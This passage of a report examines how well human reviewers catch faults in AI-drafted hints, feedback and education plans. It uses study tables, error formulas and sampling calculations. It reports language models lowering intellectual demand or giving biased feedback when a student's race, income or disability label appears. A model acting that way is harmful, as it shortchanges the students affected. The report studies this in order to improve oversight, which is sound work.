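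An audit can address the third question by using three versions of each prompt: one with no description of the student, one with only the label, and one with a specific need, such as "reads slowly but understands the text when he hears it". Reviewers who don't know which version was used score each output separately for access and intellectual demand. When the prompt states the need, good adaptation should raise the access score and leave the demand score unchanged. If the demand score falls when the prompt gives only the label, the model is producing less demanding work without any evidence about the student.

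Studies suggest that models often respond to the wrong information. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a stated label often had about ten times the effect of the student's real characteristics or the essay itself. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models with an expert teacher. Between drafts, the teacher significantly changed the amount of five types of feedback, while the best model changed three and some models changed none. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), bias against low-income students was strongest when the model had little other information about them.

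### What one reviewer can still do

Teachers can act on these results when they write a prompt, by describing what a student needs and leaving out labels. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, told Sparks that she might tell her writing tool that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five. The model can then adapt to that need without a diagnosis or a name to guess from. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* also advises teachers to share students' learning needs with the tool, but recommends not using AI to generate behaviour plans at all.

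A teacher reading a draft can look for what is missing as well as what is wrong, because feedback made up only of praise and spelling corrections may contain nothing false. If the prompt mentioned the student's race, language or disability, running it again without that label takes a few seconds. One comparison can't show that the tool is biased, because the two drafts would differ even if the prompt were the same. But if the second draft has a useful comment on the student's evidence, the teacher can add it to the first.

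Teachers may also fail to question a biased draft because they have the same habits. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave minority students more praise and less substantive criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. A colleague who reads the essay and the feedback without knowing who wrote the essay is better placed to ask why the feedback never mentions the argument.

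## How much checking each case supports

Studies of AI-drafted teaching materials rarely measure the same things, so it is hard to tell whose review worked best. The table compares ten cases. "Read first" means the share of items a person read before any student saw them.

| Material | Learners | Reviewer | Read first | Faults found | Learning result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
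| OATutor worked solutions | 274 adults | A researcher; six undergraduates also rated the drafts | All | 32% of drafts | Better than no hints, no clear difference from tutors' hints | Effect of the faulty hints |
| PromptHive hints | 225 college students | Two researchers | All, for format | No count | About the same as handwritten hints | Mathematical accuracy |
| Science lessons planned with ChatGPT | Pupils aged 11 to 13 | Their own teachers | Up to each teacher | Three queries about the science, none traced to ChatGPT | Not measured | Faults in the raw drafts |
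| ASSISTments explanations | About 50,000 students aged 11 to 14 | A model, then a few experts | Not reported | Not reported | Better than no help, no reliable difference from teachers' text | Faults left after review |
| Eedi chat messages | 74 students aged 13 to 15 | Qualified teachers | All | 5 factual errors in 3,617 drafts | No clear difference from human tutors | Errors the teachers missed |
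| Tutor CoPilot suggestions | 1,013 students aged 8 to 12 | Tutors with 21 months' experience on average | All that they sent | Not reported | Exit ticket passes up 4 points | Errors in the suggestions |
| Munich exam comments | 70 university students | An exam grader, afterwards | None | 7% of comments | Not measured | Effect of the errors |
| Rori chats | 8,168 students | Filters, then researchers | None | No objectionable model message among those read | Not measured | Mathematical accuracy |
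| Gemini's Guided Learning | 1,763 students | Teachers in the room | None | Not reported | 0.26 standard deviations ahead in maths | Errors in the messages |
| Taiwanese IEP forms | None (invented interviews) | Two special education teachers | All | 36% of fields changed | Not measured | Effect on any child |

Students did well in some trials where people read all the material and in one where nobody read any of it before students saw it. That is weak evidence that review makes no difference, because the models, subjects and students also differed between trials. Only the OATutor and Eedi trials have both a count of faults and a learning result, and a person read every item in both. None of the ten studies randomly varied the amount of review, and none reported separate results for students with disabilities.

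### Errors left after review

Without such a trial, the formula for the residual error rate gives a rough idea of what more reading would achieve. For N items, the expected number still faulty is

N × e × (1 − s × d),

where e is again the error rate, s the share read and d the detection rate. Take 1,000 statistics hints with the 13% error rate that OATutor's had after self-consistency, so that 130 are faulty. If a reviewer reads them all and catches 80% of the faults, 26 remain. If the reviewer reads a random fifth just as carefully and the school corrects only the faults found there, about 109 remain.

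Reviewers find fewer faults per hour as drafts improve. At OATutor's pace of 38 seconds a hint, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults finds about ten an hour when 13% of hints are faulty. When 1% are faulty, the reviewer finds fewer than one an hour, and at 0.1%, about one every 13 hours. When faults are this rare, automation bias probably lowers the detection rate too.

### How much reviewers catch

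The 80% is an assumption. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to plant errors and count how many the reviewers notice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of the alterations were clear enough to count. Raters disagreed with the altered scores only 44% of the time, although the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. They also disagreed with 10% of the sound scores.

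Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can still detect unreliable output, because the experts agreed less with an altered score than with a sound one in 77% of comparisons. But a reviewer approving drafts has to judge each one separately, and these experts missed more than half of the errors when they did that.

The planted errors were in ratings, which leave more room for disagreement than algebra does. But one video's narration contained a real mistake, placing DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis rather than before meiosis begins. The AI judge noticed this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they first watched the video, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

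Engineering students did much better in Deutsch and Oca (2026), *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. The 38 students judged four short physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and rejected the wrong ones 92% of the time. But judging was their only task and half the solutions were wrong, whereas a teacher who approves hints between lessons expects most of them to be right. Students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions.

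The students' caution also led them to reject 21% of the correct solutions. If 10 hints in 1,000 are faulty, reviewers like these students would catch nine of them and reject about 209 good ones. A school that tests its reviewers should therefore count false alarms as well as misses.

People who are busy learning catch far fewer errors than people who are asked to judge. Li and colleagues found that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. One reason, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, is that some participants saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with what they already knew. That strategy can't protect beginners, who have little prior knowledge to compare a reply with. The summary gives no separate detection rate for learners with little prior knowledge. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

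The same team tested two remedies in Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning that appears on every reply doesn't indicate which replies are wrong.

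University teaching assistants are closer to the reviewers a school would use. In *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*, Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues gave assistants AI-drafted comments on students' programs to review and modify. AICET's summary of the findings, *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, reports that the AI's feedback had a precision of 87%, compared with 88% for the assistants. When the drafts were guiding questions, the assistants took longer to respond than assistants who had no AI. *Closing the Loop*, by Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2025), reports that some assistants in the study relied on the drafts so heavily that they failed to correct inaccuracies.

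Reviewers also differ a great deal in how often they edit. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 drafts of feedback that 117 teachers could accept or edit. The teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Nearly half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised about two thirds of theirs.

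A teacher who never edited a draft was not necessarily inattentive, because many of these teachers probably saw only a few drafts. A teacher with a 22% chance of editing each draft would edit none of three drafts 47% of the time. Edits also don't always improve a draft. Borchers and colleagues found that teachers often cut an explanation down to a brief correction, which may suit a confident student better than one who is lost. They did not measure accuracy, so their data can't show whether the teachers who edited often were right or the other teachers were.

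Such differences could still affect students unequally. If 7% of drafts are faulty, and half of the teachers catch 80% of the faults while the other half catch 10%, teachers catch 45% of faults on average. The first group's students would see faults in 1.4% of their feedback, and the second group's students in 6.3%.

The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 hints, 130 of them faulty, with the measured rates.

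| Detection rate | Who was tested | Faults left if they read all 1,000 | Faults left if they read a random 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Engineering students asked to judge solutions | 10 | 106 |
| 80% | Nobody (assumed) | 26 | 109 |
| 44% | Experts checking an AI's ratings | 73 | 119 |
| 15% | Learners using a faulty chatbot | 111 | 126 |

None of these experiments tested whether teachers would approve hints or lessons with planted errors, so a school should test its own reviewers this way rather than adopt one of the rates.

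A good test would include drafts with information missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all passages or details Litvak had deleted. The study tested research papers rather than lessons and did not count false alarms, but a reviewer can similarly miss a service left out of an education plan. Every sentence in the draft may be correct, so the reviewer needs a list of what the plan should contain.

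### What a clean sample shows

The rule of three, which limits the error rate to about 3/n after n clean items, comes from a short calculation. If a share p of all items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. So n × p is about 3, and for 300 clean hints the limit is about 1%.

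The rule assumes the reviewer would have noticed any fault. If the reviewer notices only a fraction d of faults, the limit rises to 3/(n × d), or about 2.3% for 300 hints and a detection rate of 44%. The rule also assumes the items are independent. A sample of 300 messages from ten conversations provides less information than one message from each of 300 conversations, because one misreading can cause faults throughout a conversation.

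Now suppose that only 15 of the 300 hints went to students with disabilities. With so few items the approximation is too rough, but the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%.

The sample puts the overall error rate at no more than about 1%, but almost a fifth of disabled students' hints could therefore still be faulty, because a small group has little effect on the average. If disabled students receive 5% of the hints and 18% of those are faulty, they add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. When a group receives a share w of the items and the overall error rate is at most L, the group's own error rate can be as high as L/w. Here that is 1% divided by 0.05, or 20%.

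Solving this with a larger random sample would take a lot of time. To include 300 hints for disabled students, a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 hints, which takes 63 hours at 38 seconds each. Drawing 300 from each group separately means reading 600, which takes a little over six hours. In a bank of 1,000 hints, only about 50 would be for disabled students, and one person can read all of those in about half an hour. Doing so eliminates sampling error, so the only remaining error comes from problems the reviewer misses.

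"Students with disabilities" is also too broad a group for a single sample. A faulty image description affects a blind student but not a student with dyslexia. It makes more sense to draw a separate sample for each format, such as raised charts, audio, simplified text and translations. If every student gets the same hint, reviewers can use one sample but have to judge each hint once for each kind of need. These reviews find faulty items, but detecting unequal treatment that shows only on average still requires a paired audit.

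Topics need separate samples for the same reason. In the Munich exam, Herklotz and colleagues gave the model correct answers, but it still made errors on 25 of the 38 tasks. A reviewer who sampled only the other 13 tasks would have found no errors.

### What expert approval misses

A detection rate covers only what an expert would consider a fault. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared students' and experts' opinions of hints that GPT-4 wrote about students' faulty programs in an online Python course. The students marked each hint as helpful or unhelpful. Two experts later judged whether each hint was correct, informative and easy to understand, and whether it revealed too much.

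The experts approved 105 of the 139 hints that students had rated, including 37 that students had found unhelpful. Cohen's kappa for these counts is about 0.26, so experts and students agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

In one case, a student had to combine the sheets of several Excel files. GPT-4's hint was to check the file path, and the experts approved it. But before asking for the hint, the student had written that the difficulty was merging the sheets when one file had only one sheet, and GPT-4 never received that note.

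Students' ratings are not always a better guide. For ten of the 37 hints, the student seems to have wanted more of the answer than the experts thought wise. For another 16, the hint did not account for something about the student, such as their main worry, an earlier hint or how far they had got. The researchers could not explain the other 11. The 16 were 15% of the hints that the experts approved, and their faults were not on the experts' checklist. When the researchers added checks for these faults, the experts rejected all 16, but this was an easy test because the new checks came from those same cases.

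Many studies ask only experts to judge the material. In Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024), *Howzat?*, 44 programming teachers ranked hints without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked GPT-4's hints above those of experienced teachers when the prompt was well designed. They preferred hints of 80 to 160 words with a US reading grade of nine or below. Such hints may still be too hard for a weak reader, and no students took part in the ranking. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the tutors' decision on every message, but only an overall helpfulness rating from the 27 students who answered a survey.

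Students can also decide when an expert should step in. In *Closing the Loop*, Phung and colleagues let students on a Python course send unhelpful AI hints to an instructor. The students rated 146 of 673 hints as unhelpful but sent only 16 to an instructor, and waited an average of 13.5 hours for a reply. One of the researchers rated seven of the 16 replies as high-quality. Seven of the 16 hints were wrong, and only one of those received a high-quality reply.

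These numbers are small, but they suggest that the problems a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. If so, reviewers are least likely to catch errors on the kinds of problems where the model makes the most. A school that measures its reviewers' detection rate by planting easy errors will then underestimate how many errors remain.

### Severity and reversibility

A count of faults gives a clumsy hint the same weight as a wrong goal in an education plan. One way to weigh them is by the student time that each fault wastes. On that basis, an item is worth reading if

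k × e × d × h > t,

where k is the number of students who will see the item, h is the time a fault costs each of them, and t is the time it takes to read.

If a bad hint wastes five minutes of a student's time, 7% of hints are bad, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones, reading a hint saves each student an average of 17 seconds but takes the reviewer 38. On these figures, a stored hint is worth a separate reading if at least three students will see it, but a live hint that one student will see is not. If only one hint in 1,000 is bad, the threshold rises to about 160 students.

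A goal in an education plan affects only one student, but a bad goal can lead to 90 hours of lessons on the wrong skill. If 5% of drafted goals are bad in this way and the reviewer catches 80% of them, checking a goal saves an average of 3.6 hours of lesson time, so spending fifteen minutes with the student's record is clearly worthwhile.

The formula gives a student's minute and a teacher's minute equal weight, and a school may disagree with that. The school can also use a higher h for students who have nobody at home to ask. Some harms can't be measured in minutes, so a person should read a safety instruction for a workshop machine, or take over when a child is in distress, whatever the calculation gives.

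The harm a fault causes also depends on how easily someone can undo it. A platform that stores its hints and records who saw them can correct a bad hint and tell those students. A school can amend an education plan during the year, but only if someone notices the mistake. Good records of who received what are therefore useful even when review is thorough, because they reduce the harm from errors that reviewers miss.

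### Reading everything, or reading according to risk

The best argument for having an expert read everything before it is used is that nobody can reliably say in advance which items are dangerous. The shortened workshop instruction that reversed the meaning of the original, for example, would probably have counted as routine text simplification. Vulnerable learners may be the least able to notice when such an item gets through. A universal rule is also harder to weaken than one that exempts low-risk material, because a school that is short of staff can always decide that more of its material is low-risk.

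The best argument for matching review to risk is that reviewers have limited attention, and spreading it evenly wastes much of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are high-stakes and the rest are ordinary. In each group 5% are faulty, and a high-stakes fault does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A reviewer has ten and a half hours, enough to read every item for 38 seconds or only the high-stakes items for about six minutes each. Assume that quick reading catches 44% of faults and slow reading catches 90%.

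| How the reviewer spends the time | Faults left | Harm left (ordinary fault = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 items quickly | 28 | 305 |
| Reads only the 100 high-stakes items slowly | about 46 | 95 |

Reading everything quickly leaves fewer faults than reading the high-stakes items slowly, but three times as much harm. The result depends on the assumptions about the reviewer and on how well the school sorts its items. If slow reading also caught only 44% of faults, it would leave 325 units of harm, slightly more than reading everything quickly. Slow reading would also lose its advantage if the school misfiled nearly half of the high-stakes items as ordinary.

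*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a paper on the automated reviewer DeanLLM, recommends a similar approach. Low-risk drafting could use cheaper models with review, while technical or high-stakes feedback should use stronger models for both writing and reviewing.

Sorting by risk works best with information that doesn't come from the model, such as the type of document, the number of students who will see it and whether a mistake can be undone. Whether a model gives the same answer each time is a less reliable guide. Deutsch and Oca showed GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each, and on two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time. Teachers' past edits are not ideal either, because they reflect teachers' habits rather than errors. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, a program could predict fairly well from the text alone which drafts teachers would edit, but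 not which drafts contained errors. Whatever the method, someone should regularly read a random sample of the items marked low-risk, with a separate sample for each group of learners.

The two approaches often lead to the same decision. Under either one, an expert should read every education plan, because the stakes are high, and every stored hint, because many students see it. The approaches differ mainly over live chat, where each message has one reader and a delay can do more harm than a small mistake. Requiring a tutor to approve every message may protect vulnerable learners less than it seems to, because at the pace of Eedi's capacity test a tutor had about 11 seconds for each draft. Unless a school pays for more time than that, its tutors may approve every message and still miss many of the faults.
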